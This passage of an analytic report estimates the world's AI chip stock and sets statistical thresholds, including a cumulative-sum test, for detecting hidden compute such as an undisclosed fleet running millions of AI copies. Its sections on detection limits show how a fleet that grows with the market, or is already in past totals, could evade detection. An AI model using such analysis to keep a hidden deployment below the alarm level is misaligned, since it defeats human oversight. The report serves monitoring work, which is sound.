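In the same remarks he said Google was still "supply constrained". When customers want more tokens than a company can serve, its chips limit its token count, which then no longer measures demand. Epoch AI finds that token demand appears to be growing much faster than supply, so other providers may also be supply constrained.

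Finally, each company's growth includes customers it took from competitors. Rijo cites an estimate by the analytics company Comscore that Gemini's share of American prompts across seven AI assistants rose from 17 percent in January 2026 to 30 percent in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70 to 50 percent. Comscore didn't publish its sample sizes, but if the estimate is roughly right, Gemini's American prompts would have grown by about three quarters in five months even if the total across all seven assistants had stayed flat. Applying Google's growth rate to the whole industry would therefore overestimate legitimate use.

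No single company's token count covers open-weight models, such as those from China's DeepSeek, because anyone can run them on their own chips. Epoch AI thinks demand for these models may also be surging.

### Choosing a series

The chip and power series make the best baseline because the observed compute, from which the baseline is subtracted, is also measured in chips or power. Converting tokens to chips would add a several-fold error. Power has another advantage, because a company's disclosed figure covers everything it runs, including models it has never announced. But such figures are rare, are available only after the year has ended, and don't show what the chips were used for.

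Google's API token count is a better guide than its total token count to how quickly outside demand is changing. Google reports it every quarter, probably using a consistent definition, and it excludes AI answers that Google inserts into its own products. I'd use it to judge whether a sudden rise in Google's chip use is commercially plausible, but not to calculate the size of the rise. The total count is more useful for showing how fast a company can change its own computing load by changing a product.

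Revenue is the earliest sign of a surge in paying demand, but it leaves out free users and in-house use. In-house use can be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median researcher's daily use of AI agents in October 2026 at $2,400 at customer prices, up 62 percent in a month. A hypothetical staff of 1,000 researchers, all at the median, would use $2.4 million of tokens a day. If half of that price is margin, the other half would pay for about 22,000 Blackwell GPUs at the previous section's $2.26 an hour, or some 56,000 H100e. This compute would not appear in OpenAI's revenue, and it is about the size of the million-copy deployment described above.

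Agentic inference capacity is the series to use for converting a number of unexplained chips into the number of AI copies they could run. It gives an upper limit on how much anyone served, not an estimate of the actual amount.

### How simple forecasts performed

The accountant usually needs a baseline for today, but the latest published figures are months old, so the accountant has to forecast. The obvious method is to assume that the most recent growth rate will continue. The table applies this method to several of the series above.

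| Figure to forecast | Growth rate assumed | Forecast | Actual | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all tokens, October 2025 | 2.04-fold a month (May to June 2025) | 17 quadrillion | 1.3 quadrillion | 13 |
| Google, all tokens, May 2026 | 49-fold a year (to May 2025) | 24 quadrillion | 3.2 quadrillion | 7.4 |
| Google, all tokens, May 2026 | 1.33-fold in four months (June to October 2025) | 2.1 quadrillion | 3.2 quadrillion | 0.67 |
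| Google, API tokens a minute, Q3 2026 | 1.38-fold a quarter (Q1 to Q2 2026) | 30 billion | 32 billion | 0.95 |
| OpenAI, power, end of 2025 | 3-fold a year (2024) | 1.8 GW | 1.9 GW | 0.95 |
| Anthropic, run rate, end of March 2026 | 10-fold a year (2025) | $16 billion | $30 billion | 0.53 |

The largest forecast errors come from Google's total token count. The forecast based on growth from May to June 2025 was 13 times too high after four months, and the one based on growth over the year to May 2025 was more than seven times too high a year later. Both assumed that what were probably one-time changes, such as the switch to reasoning models, would repeat. The Decoder correctly pointed out in October 2025 that growth had already slowed, but a forecast that extended the slower rate of mid-2025 would have been a third too low by May 2026.

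Google's API tokens were much easier to forecast. The same method, applied to each quarter, was off by 11, 16 and 5 percent. OpenAI's power was also within about 5 percent of its forecast, but this is only one test and the published figures are rounded.

Even a small percentage error in a growth forecast can amount to a lot of chips. OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold in 2024, and the same growth in 2025 would have given it 1.45 million H100e at the end of that year. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.74 million. The forecast is 17 percent below that estimate, a difference of nearly 300,000 H100e, which is about six times what a million copies with medium inputs would need.

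Epoch AI bases its worldwide forecast on spending. The largest cloud companies have been increasing capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so a year's purchases should buy about 2.2 times as much computing power (1.7 × 1.3) as the year before. Epoch AI takes this to imply roughly 2-fold to 3-fold growth in capacity. Companies announce their spending plans, so an accountant can check the forecast against them before the chips arrive.

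### Drawing a prediction interval

A forecast should come with a range that runs from the forecast divided by some factor *k* to the forecast multiplied by *k*. The range should be symmetrical on a logarithmic scale like this because growth compounds, so forecast errors multiply instead of adding. A range that added and subtracted the same amount would extend below zero if it were wide enough to cover Google's total token count.

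To find *k*, take the natural logarithm of each past growth factor. Call the standard deviation of these logarithms *s* and their number *n*. For a forecast *h* periods ahead:

k = exp(t × s × √(h + h²/n))

The first term under the square root covers the variation that builds up from period to period. The second covers the error in the average growth rate, which affects every future period in the same direction, so it becomes the larger term in long forecasts. The multiplier *t* sets how much of the probability the range covers. For a 90 percent range, *t* is 1.64 with many past observations and 2.35 with only four, because four observations give a poor estimate of *s*.

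Google's API tokens have grown by an average factor of 1.46 a quarter, and *s* is 0.064. The forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 is 47 billion tokens a minute, with a range from 40 to 55 billion. For the third quarter of 2027, it is 146 billion, with a range from 95 to 225 billion. Even for this series, the most predictable token series available, the high end of the one-year forecast is more than twice the low end.

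Google's total token count gives a far wider range. An accountant who applied the method in October 2025 to the four figures published by then, adjusting for the unequal gaps between them, would have forecast 9.8 quadrillion tokens for May 2026, with a range from 0.17 to 550 quadrillion. The true figure, 3.2 quadrillion, falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that almost any figure would.

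The formula also assumes that future growth will vary about as much as past growth did. A short, steady record can therefore make the range too narrow.

### Anthropic in early 2026

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's revenue run rate grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. At its earlier growth rate of tenfold a year, already the fastest ever for a company of its size, it would have reached $16 billion by the end of March and around $20 billion by May. A baseline that assumed tenfold growth would have been too low by nearly a factor of two within three months. Epoch AI notes that tripling every quarter would mean about 80-fold growth a year, which it calls almost certainly unsustainable.

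If Anthropic's growth had previously been as steady from quarter to quarter as Google's API traffic, the March figure would have been more than eight standard deviations above the forecast, which is practically impossible under a bell curve. Since growth that far above the forecast did occur, an accountant needs a wider upper range for a single company than its own recent record suggests, perhaps one based on past surges across many companies.

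Compute grew more slowly than revenue. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was reportedly set to double its compute spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. It also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium, so its compute probably grew less than its spending.

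Colossus 1 was already running when Anthropic rented it, so the deal shifted 300,000 H100e from xAI's total to Anthropic's without adding to the world's stock of chips. An estimate that adds those chips to Anthropic's fleet without subtracting them from xAI's counts them twice.

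## Counting the world's AI chips and who uses them

An accountant also needs a count of the hardware to compare with the baseline. Outsiders can follow AI chips through five stages: sale, installation, ownership, use and location. Epoch AI has databases for every stage except installation, which it estimates from sales figures. The table shows the count at the end of 2025, the latest date with a figure for every stage.

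| Stage | H100e | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | about 20 million | 100% |
| Running | about 16 million, or 12 million if installation is slow | 80% or 60% |
| Owner identified | 15.7 million | 78% |
| User identified (five developers) | about 6.1 million | 30% |
| Site identified | about 3 million | 15% |

### Chips sold

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies mostly on company revenue, reported prices and analysts' estimates. For Nvidia, which accounts for over 60 percent of the total, Epoch AI splits quarterly revenue among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then divides each part by an average price. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates sales of 541,000 B300s at about $43,000 each and 347,000 B200s at about $37,000. Together they brought in about $36 billion and added 2.2 million H100e. Nvidia has also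 disclosed total shipments for its last two chip generations, which gives Epoch AI an independent check on its estimates.

The other four makers need more guesswork:

- Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom. Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's AI revenue, estimates Google's part of it, and divides by a price built up from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin.
- AMD reports its AI chips and its server processors as one business. Josh You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, assume that AI chips made up 25 to 40 percent of that business in the second quarter of 2025, which means revenue of anywhere from $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion.
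- Amazon publishes little. Josh You and colleagues counted about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two large campuses, judged that these were about half of all Trainium2 chips, and settled on 2.5 million, with 2 to 3 million as the plausible range. Each half million is worth about 330,000 H100e.
- For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' figures, which disagree. For 2025, estimates of its newest chip ran from 300,000 to 653,000 units, while the US Commerce Department put Huawei's whole AI chip output at 200,000.

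Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Huawei in 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. The Commerce Department's figure would come to about 150,000 H100e, far below that range. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China. Even if the department's figure were right for all of Huawei's output, the world total would fall by less than 2 percent. Still, a stated interval can leave out a serious rival estimate, as this one does.

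Most of Epoch AI's intervals for individual chips span about a factor of two. The total is more certain because some of the errors cancel. Epoch AI's median estimates for the third quarter of 2025 add up to 3.9 million H100e. If every estimate were wrong in the same direction, the 90 percent range would run from 17 percent below that figure to 20 percent above it. If the errors were independent, it would be about 8 percent either way. The relative error σ of the total is therefore somewhere between 5 and 11 percent, or slightly more, since Epoch AI gives no interval for Amazon. Some Nvidia errors cancel because revenue is fixed, so an estimate with too many B300s will have too few B200s. An error in Nvidia's average prices doesn't cancel, and it affects every quarter in which Epoch AI uses those prices.

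AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* offers a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate of the total stock. It projected tenfold growth to 100 million H100e between March 2025 and December 2027, which implies a starting stock of 10 million. Epoch AI's median estimates add up to 9.6 million by the end of March 2025. The two figures could still share an error if both relied on the same company reports.

The count also changes after publication. By May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, well above the January total in its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The January data covered only the first few weeks of the last quarter of 2025 because Nvidia and Broadcom hadn't yet reported the rest.

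Epoch AI's November 2026 figures run to the middle of the year. The medians published in January add up to 12.6 million H100e for mid-2025, so at the 2.6-fold growth Li found, the stock would reach about 33 million a year later. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports 2.5-fold annual growth in quarterly sales. Buyers acquired 9 million H100e in the year to mid-2025, so that growth would add about 22.5 million the next year and bring the stock to about 35 million. The two estimates differ by about 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

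Neither figure includes chips sold since June. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier. The stock of chips is therefore probably well above 35 million by now.

### Chips installed

Epoch AI counts a chip as sold when its maker records the revenue, which usually happens when the maker delivers it to the next company in the supply chain, such as a server assembler. Nobody can use the chip until it has been built into a server, shipped to a data center, installed, and supplied with power.

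There is little direct evidence on how long AI chips take to enter use after delivery. Epoch AI cites a report from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, of about three months between delivery and first revenue. By late 2025, CoreWeave had cut this to weeks. Many of other buyers' GB200 racks reportedly sat idle for months in early 2025 because of overheating. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of one quarter.

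If the stock of sold chips grows by a factor *g* each year and installation takes *L* years, then:

running chips = chips sold × g^(−L)

With a one-quarter lag between sale and use, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, the total sold by the end of September. With a two-quarter lag, the figure is about 12 million, the total sold by the end of June. For mid-2026, with 33 million sold and *g* at 2.6, the formula gives about 26 million running with a one-quarter lag and 20 million with a two-quarter lag. Between 7 and 13 million H100e would then have been in warehouses, in transit or under installation. Sales data can't distinguish these chips from chips running undetected.

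A single lag for all chips is also a simplification. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of a market in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start immediately. If sales tripled the stock every year, a uniform one-year lag would imply that a third of all chips were running. The true share would be 56 percent, because a third of the chips sold in the past year would also be running.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, which makes its count slightly too high. The error can't be large yet, because all the chips sold before 2024 add up to only about 1.6 million H100e. Even if owners had scrapped every one, the end-2025 total would fall by 8 percent. Epoch AI also leaves out Nvidia's unsold inventory and the custom chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which makes the count too low, though Epoch AI says those two companies make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon.

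### Chips with a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten break down the 4.5 million chips, out of 20.2 million, that Epoch AI had not traced to a company. They call the units chips, but the totals match Epoch AI's count in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the 4.5 million to Chinese buyers as a group, excluding smuggled chips. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

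Epoch AI assigns Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the companies that designed them. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data center revenue comes from its biggest customers, usually about half, but not how much comes from each one. Epoch AI therefore starts from estimates by Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia and adjusts them to fit Nvidia's statements and the customers' own spending.

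Analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 11 percent in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending even as Meta rapidly expanded its AI data centers. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13 percent. It kept Microsoft at 21 percent and put Amazon and Google at about 9 percent each. It estimated Oracle's share at 7 to 8 percent, with wider error bars because few analysts cover its purchases.

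By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e, so each percentage point of its sales is roughly 130,000 H100e. That is more than twice what a million AI copies with 25,000-token inputs would need. If Epoch AI moves a point from Amazon to Google, the split between the five big customers and everyone else doesn't change. But if those five together bought 50 percent of Nvidia's chips and Epoch AI assumed 55 percent, it would credit them with about 650,000 H100e that belong to other owners.

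The share method limits how much errors in the total affect the remainder. If Epoch AI overestimates Nvidia's output by 10 percent, it also overestimates each customer's chips and the unassigned remainder by about 10 percent. For the remainder, that is an error of a few hundred thousand H100e. If Epoch AI instead counted each owner's chips independently, the remainder would contain the whole error of more than a million H100e.

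Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, not to the developer that runs them. Data center builders or outside investors share ownership of some chips, which Epoch AI assigns informally.

### Chips with a known user

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the five American developers that Epoch AI believes have the most compute. The database counts a developer as using any chip available to it, even an idle one. The table gives Epoch AI's launch estimates for the end of 2025. The relative errors again come from treating each estimate as a bell curve.

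| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Relative error σ | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 16% | Power capacity it disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 30% | Assumed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 22% | OpenAI's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 31% | Assumed share of Meta's chips |
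| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 7% | Chips at two known campuses |

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are at the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 campuses near Memphis. Its parent, SpaceX, is now a public company and has described both campuses in detail. Epoch AI counts 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 Blackwells at Colossus 1, plus 110,000 Blackwells in the first phase of Colossus 2, for a total of 554,000 H100e. The remaining uncertainty is whether some of the second phase of Colossus 2 was running by December 31, to which Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance, and how much capacity SpaceXAI used elsewhere, probably 30,000 to 120,000 H100e.

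Even this estimate has changed. Epoch AI's methodology page gives 635,000 H100e, with an interval from 587,000 to 787,000. The upper end is 87,000 higher than in the launch post, and most of the gap between it and the central estimate comes from uncertainty about the second phase.

For Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, Epoch AI has to multiply several uncertain quantities. It estimates that Google owned 5 million H100e, of which 69 percent were running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the other, or 46 percent overall:

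5.0 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million

Google hasn't published either of the last two shares, and Epoch AI's ranges for them are 20 to 61 percent and 40 to 81 percent. The calculation for Meta's lab has the same weakness. Meta uses many of its chips for the systems that choose what posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI assumes that the lab gets between 33 and 80 percent of the running fleet, a range it describes as "vibe-sy".

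Two indirect measures of Anthropic's compute disagree. OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. If its fleet were also 42 percent the size of OpenAI's, it would have about 730,000 H100e, which is below Epoch AI's 90 percent interval. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, or that it pays less per unit of compute because it uses more Google and Amazon chips. The higher figure implied by the memo also fits the sites better. Two Amazon campuses alone probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and it rents many other chips.

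### Why the five developers probably use less than half

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the 16 million running at the end of 2025. Before these estimates, Epoch AI reached a similar result in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, which put OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at 20 to 30 percent of running compute and the labs inside Google and Meta at roughly 15 percent.

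The five probably account for under half of running compute, and the main reason to doubt this is that installation may be slow. With a two-quarter lag, only 12 million H100e were running, and the five's 6.1 million would be 51 percent of that. But slow installation also reduces the running fleets of Google and Meta, from which Epoch AI derives two of the five estimates, and adjusting for that lowers the share to about 47 percent. With a one-quarter lag, the five would need 8 million H100e to reach half. The upper ends of all five intervals add up to only 8.8 million, so almost every estimate would have to be far too low at once.

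About 10 million running H100e then belong to other users. Epoch AI's figures give rough sizes for some of them:

- Google's other work and cloud customers use 1.2 to 1.8 million. The range depends on how many of these chips Google rents to Anthropic, whose fleet is already in the total.
- Meta's recommendation systems and other uses outside its AI lab take about 0.8 million.
- Chinese companies run about 0.9 million, if they install chips as quickly as everyone else.
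- Microsoft may use up to 0.4 million to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers.

That leaves roughly 6 to 7 million H100e without a published figure for any particular use. Epoch AI's list of likely users includes smaller language model developers, companies serving open-weight models, and groups using AI for images, audio, biology or robotics. Epoch AI doesn't know the size of the AI labs inside Microsoft and Amazon, but says they could be large.

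These figures are also nearly a year old. Epoch AI has no formal estimates of developers' use after December 2025, only pieces of evidence. For example, the two Colossus campuses had grown to about 1.4 million H100e by September 2026, when Epoch AI wrote its methodology. Chip companies sold about 13 million H100e in the first half of 2026, more than twice what the five developers were using at the start of the year.

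### Chips at a known site

Epoch AI's data center database covers the smallest part of the stock of AI chips. Researchers find candidate sites through public sources, then use permits, company documents and satellite images to confirm their size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that these sites hold about 3 million of the 20.2 million H100e total, or 15 percent. The Colossus campuses and the two Amazon campuses probably account for about 1.2 million of these.

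Epoch AI deliberately looked for large sites that it could check from public sources, and nobody has published a search for most of the remaining 85 percent. The 15 percent figure therefore doesn't show how much a determined search could find, or that the rest is hard to locate.

Analysts can have a fair idea of how much compute a country holds without knowing the addresses of most of the buildings that house it. Understanding AI, for example, cites an Epoch AI estimate that over 70 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

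Chips can be hard to count even at one of the most closely watched data centers in the world. In January 2026, Josh You and colleagues expected Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to have a million Trainium2 chips online that month, partly because Amazon had announced a million. In the methodology it published in September, Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 700,000 at the end of 2025. The difference is about 200,000 H100e, and it also affects the sales count, because Epoch AI based its estimate of Amazon's total output on the same campus.

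### An error budget

An error budget lists the sources of error in an estimate and how much each contributes. This one covers the estimate of running compute left at the end of 2025 after subtracting the five developers' compute.

| Source of error | Type | Size, as a standard deviation (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Installation lag | Systematic | about 1.8 million |
| Chip sales (prices, product mix) | Mostly systematic | 0.8–1.8 million |
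| The five developers' use | Partly random | 0.7–1.4 million |

The lag figure comes from Epoch AI's range of half a quarter to two quarters, which gives about 18 million running chips at the shortest lag and 12 million at the longest. The sales figure applies the 5 to 11 percent error to 16 million running chips. For the developers, the lower figure assumes that the errors in the five estimates are independent, and the higher figure assumes that they all go in the same direction.

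Some of those errors are correlated. To convert OpenAI's power into chips, Epoch AI multiplies the power of each server by 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment, with a range of 1.00 to 1.35. If the right multiplier were 1.35, OpenAI's median estimate would fall by about 270,000 H100e. Anthropic's would fall too, because Epoch AI uses the same multiplier for Anthropic's Nvidia chips. Slow installation also affects both sides of the subtraction. Assuming an installation lag of two quarters instead of one lowers the world's running stock by 4 million H100e, but lowers the five developers' total by only about half a million.

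If the three sources are independent, their combined standard deviation is about 2 to 3 million H100e, or 13 to 18 percent of the running stock. Retired chips also inflate the count by less than 1.6 million, and 0.4 million can shift either way depending on who is counted as using the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models. Assigning a chip to the wrong owner has little effect on the world total.

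Installation lag is probably the largest measurement error. It is systematic, so another year of sales data would not reduce it much, but better information about installation would. Most of these errors are percentages of the stock, so they grow with it. At mid-2026 levels, the same percentages come to between 3 and 5 million H100e, not including any threshold for how large an anomaly must be to count.

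### What "unexplained" means today

The biggest problem, which the list of measurement errors leaves out, is the 6 to 7 million H100e without a published figure. That is at least twice the combined standard deviation. Better sales data could show how large this remainder is, but not who is using it.

There is little reason to think that much of the remainder is secret. Epoch AI's "Other" category covers owners that it doesn't list separately, which in its charts include companies such as Tesla whose chips it can estimate with confidence. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said that customers outside the biggest cloud and internet companies were leading its growth. Those buyers are harder for outsiders to identify, so the unlisted part of the market may grow faster than the part that Epoch AI knows best.

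Most of the remainder is presumably ordinary business, but that is an inference from what companies are known to do with AI chips, and nobody has checked it. Even a small secret share would be a large operation. One percent of 6 million H100e is 60,000, which could run about 1.2 million copies of a model the size of Kimi K2.6 with 25,000-token inputs.

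## How large an anomaly must be to count

Most compute without a published use is presumably ordinary business, so an accountant can't treat all of it as suspicious. The accountant has to estimate how much compute there would be if nobody were hiding anything, then decide how far the observed compute must exceed that estimate to justify an alarm. In this section, "anomaly" means the observed compute minus the estimate.

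### Deriving the threshold

If nobody is hiding anything and the errors follow a bell curve, the anomaly averages zero and stays below 1.645*s* in 95 percent of cases, where *s* is its standard deviation. An accountant who raises an alarm when the anomaly exceeds 1.645*s* therefore has a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

If somebody hides a footprint of size *H*, the anomaly averages *H* instead. To exceed the alarm level 95 percent of the time, *H* has to be another 1.645*s* above it:

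smallest detectable footprint = 1.645*s* + 1.645*s* = 3.29*s*

Suppose *s* is 1 million H100e. The alarm then goes off at about 1.6 million, but a hidden footprint of exactly that size triggers it only half the time, because the errors are as likely to lower the count as to raise it. A footprint of 3.3 million triggers it 95 percent of the time.

A 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of an estimate, so it is 3.29 standard deviations wide, the same size as the smallest detectable footprint. An accountant can therefore calculate that footprint by subtracting the low end of a published interval from the high end.

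The 5 and 95 percent are conventions. The table shows what other choices would do if *s* were 2 million H100e.

| False alarm rate | Chance of detection | Multiple of *s* | Smallest detectable footprint (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 1.64 | 3.3 million |
| 20% | 95% | 2.49 | 5.0 million |
| 5% | 95% | 3.29 | 6.6 million |
| 1% | 95% | 3.97 | 7.9 million |
| 0.1% | 95% | 4.74 | 9.5 million |

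Accepting four times as many false alarms reduces the footprint by only a quarter, while halving the error would halve it. A 5 percent false alarm rate is already fairly high. An accountant who tests one total every three months would get a false alarm about once in five years, and testing many countries or companies at once would produce them much more often.

These multiples all assume a bell curve, so they are probably too low. Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 was more than eight standard deviations above what we would have predicted from a steady record.

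### What this means for the known developers

Epoch AI gives 90 percent intervals for the compute of five developers at the end of 2025. The second column of the table shows the width of each interval, which is the extra use an accountant could reliably flag if they knew exactly how much compute the developer's legitimate work needed.

| Developer | Smallest detectable footprint (H100e) | As a share of the median estimate | If the expected value is equally uncertain (H100e) |
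|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.93 million | 54% | 1.3 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 million | 97% | 2.2 million |
| Anthropic | 0.88 million | 74% | 1.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.03 million | 104% | 1.5 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.15 million | 24% | 0.2 million |

Google DeepMind could nearly double its compute use before an accountant could be confident of noticing. Even SpaceXAI, whose fleet is the easiest to count, could add about 150,000 H100e before reaching that point, enough to run about 3 million copies of a model like Kimi K2.6 with 25,000-token inputs.

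Nobody outside a company knows exactly how much compute its legitimate work needs, so the expected value has an error of its own. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

s = √(error in the count² + error in the expected value²)

When the count error and the forecast error are equal, *s* rises by 41 percent, which gives the last column. This is a realistic case for OpenAI, because the relative error in its count is about 16 percent and a forecast from its 2024 growth was 17 percent below the estimate for the end of 2025.

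The errors may not be independent. If an accountant forecasts this year's fleet from last year's and converts power into chips the same way both times, a mistake in the conversion mostly cancels out. However, so would hidden use that was already there last year.

The formula assumes that *s* is the same whether or not anything is hidden, but if the error is a fixed percentage, the error in chips grows with the fleet. DeepMind's interval stretches much further above the median than below it, which fits a percentage error better than a fixed one. In that case, the fleet can be flagged reliably only if the ratio of its actual size to its expected size is at least the high end of the interval divided by the low end, or about 2.5. For DeepMind, that means about 2.4 million extra H100e, not 1.5 million.

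### The world total

For a world total *T* with relative error σ, *s* is σ × *T*, so:

smallest detectable footprint = 3.29 × σ × *T*

Here σ must cover the errors in both the count and the expected use. The first column of results uses the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. The second uses 34 million, the midpoint of the two estimates for mid-2026.

| Relative error σ | Total of 20 million H100e | Total of 34 million H100e |
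|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 million | 22 million |
| 10% | 6.6 million | 11 million |
| 5% | 3.3 million | 5.6 million |
| 1% | 0.66 million | 1.1 million |

In practice, the accountant is near the top of the table. An error of 2 to 3 million H100e in the estimated running stock at the end of 2025 means the smallest detectable footprint is 7 to 10 million. The five developers together used about 6.1 million, so the accountant could not have been confident of noticing a hidden fleet of the same size.

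That range also leaves out the uncertainty about ordinary business. If the accountant can estimate the compute of unlisted companies only to within a standard deviation of 2 million H100e, the smallest detectable footprint rises to between 9 and 12 million. By mid-2026 the measurement errors alone had probably grown to between 3 and 5 million, which puts the smallest detectable footprint at 10 to 16 million.

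A much smaller deployment would still matter. A fleet of 100,000 H100e could run about 2 million copies with medium inputs. To flag it against a total of 20 million, an accountant would need a relative error of 0.15 percent:

100,000 ÷ (3.29 × 20 million) ≈ 0.0015

Against 34 million H100e, the error would have to be 0.09 percent. In both cases the standard deviation for the whole world is about 30,000 H100e, or 12,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Published estimates for a single Amazon campus in Indiana have differed by about 200,000 H100e.

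### How growth raises the threshold

If the relative error stays the same, the smallest detectable footprint grows as fast as the total. The table assumes a starting total of 20 million H100e, an optimistic error of 5 percent, and growth of 2.6-fold a year, the rate in the year to mid-2026. It gives the chance that each of three hypothetical hidden fleets would trigger an alarm at each date.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
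|---|---|---|---|
| World total (H100e) | 20 million | 52 million | 135 million |
| Smallest detectable footprint | 3.3 million | 8.6 million | 22 million |
| Fixed fleet of 4 million | 99% | 46% | 15% |
| Fleet that starts at 1 million and grows with the market | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Fleet that starts at 1 million and grows fivefold a year | 26% | 61% | 98% |

The fixed fleet is almost certain to trigger an alarm at first but would probably go unnoticed a year later, so an accountant who misses it at the start is unlikely to find it by waiting. The fleet that grows with the market has the same chance of triggering an alarm throughout, even as it reaches 6.8 million H100e, more than the five developers used at the end of 2025.

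A fleet becomes easier to detect only if it grows faster than the market. The fleet growing fivefold a year becomes large enough to detect after about 22 months, when it has nearly 19 million H100e, more than the whole world was running at the end of 2025.

Chips also become better at serving models, so the smallest detectable footprint grows even faster when measured in copies than in chips. At the start, 3.3 million H100e could run about 66 million copies with medium inputs. If the hidden chips improved as quickly as the world's stock did in the year to mid-2026, the smallest detectable footprint a year later could run about 300 million copies.

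### Predicting the total from past growth

The examples so far assume the error in the expected value is known. In practice, an accountant might estimate the expected value by extending past growth. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the computing power sold each quarter since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval from 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold.

If the stock starts at exactly 20 million H100e, this interval implies a total between 54 and 82 million a year later. That range is 28 million wide, so an accountant using only the trend could reliably flag hidden use only if it were at least about 28 million H100e, more than the starting stock. After two years the range would be 146 to 336 million, even if every chip count were perfect.

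The interval is also too narrow for this purpose. It covers the uncertainty in the average past growth rate, but not the scatter of individual quarters around the trend line or the possibility that growth will change. Growth did slow in the year to mid-2026, when the total rose only 2.6-fold, just below the bottom of the interval.

Applying the 3.3-fold trend to the 12.6 million H100e of mid-2025 would have predicted about 42 million a year later, but the count was probably about 33 million. Because growth had slowed, somebody could have added another 9 million hidden H100e without pushing the count above the forecast.

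Past totals can also contain hidden chips. If somebody has been buying a steady 5 percent of the world's output for years, those chips are already in the trend, and the forecast will include the next 5 percent as ordinary growth. A comparison with past growth can at best show that the hidden share has grown.

### Adding up small anomalies

Testing each quarter separately throws away information, because eight quarters in a row with a moderate surplus are much stronger evidence than one, even if no single surplus is large enough to trigger an alarm. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test for such cases, now called the cumulative-sum test. Factories use it to detect when a production line has drifted slightly out of adjustment.

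The accountant divides each quarter's anomaly by its standard deviation to get *x*, subtracts an allowance *k*, and adds the result to a running sum that can't fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + *x* − *k*)

The allowance, *k*, is usually half the shift the accountant wants to find. Without it, the sum would wander upward by chance. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and the alarm level is 4. The anomalies for eight quarters are 0.9, 1.2, 0.4, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.0 standard deviations, and none of them exceeds the single-quarter alarm level of 1.645. The running sum is 0.4, 1.1, 1.0, 2.0, 2.6, 2.9, 3.7 and then 4.2, so the alarm goes off in the eighth quarter.

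With these settings, and errors that are independent from one quarter to the next, the cumulative test takes about eight quarters on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, and it gives a false alarm about once every 340 quarters. The single-quarter test has a 26 percent chance of detecting the same shift in any given quarter, but it gives a false alarm once every 20 quarters on average. The cumulative test is better at finding a small, persistent surplus.

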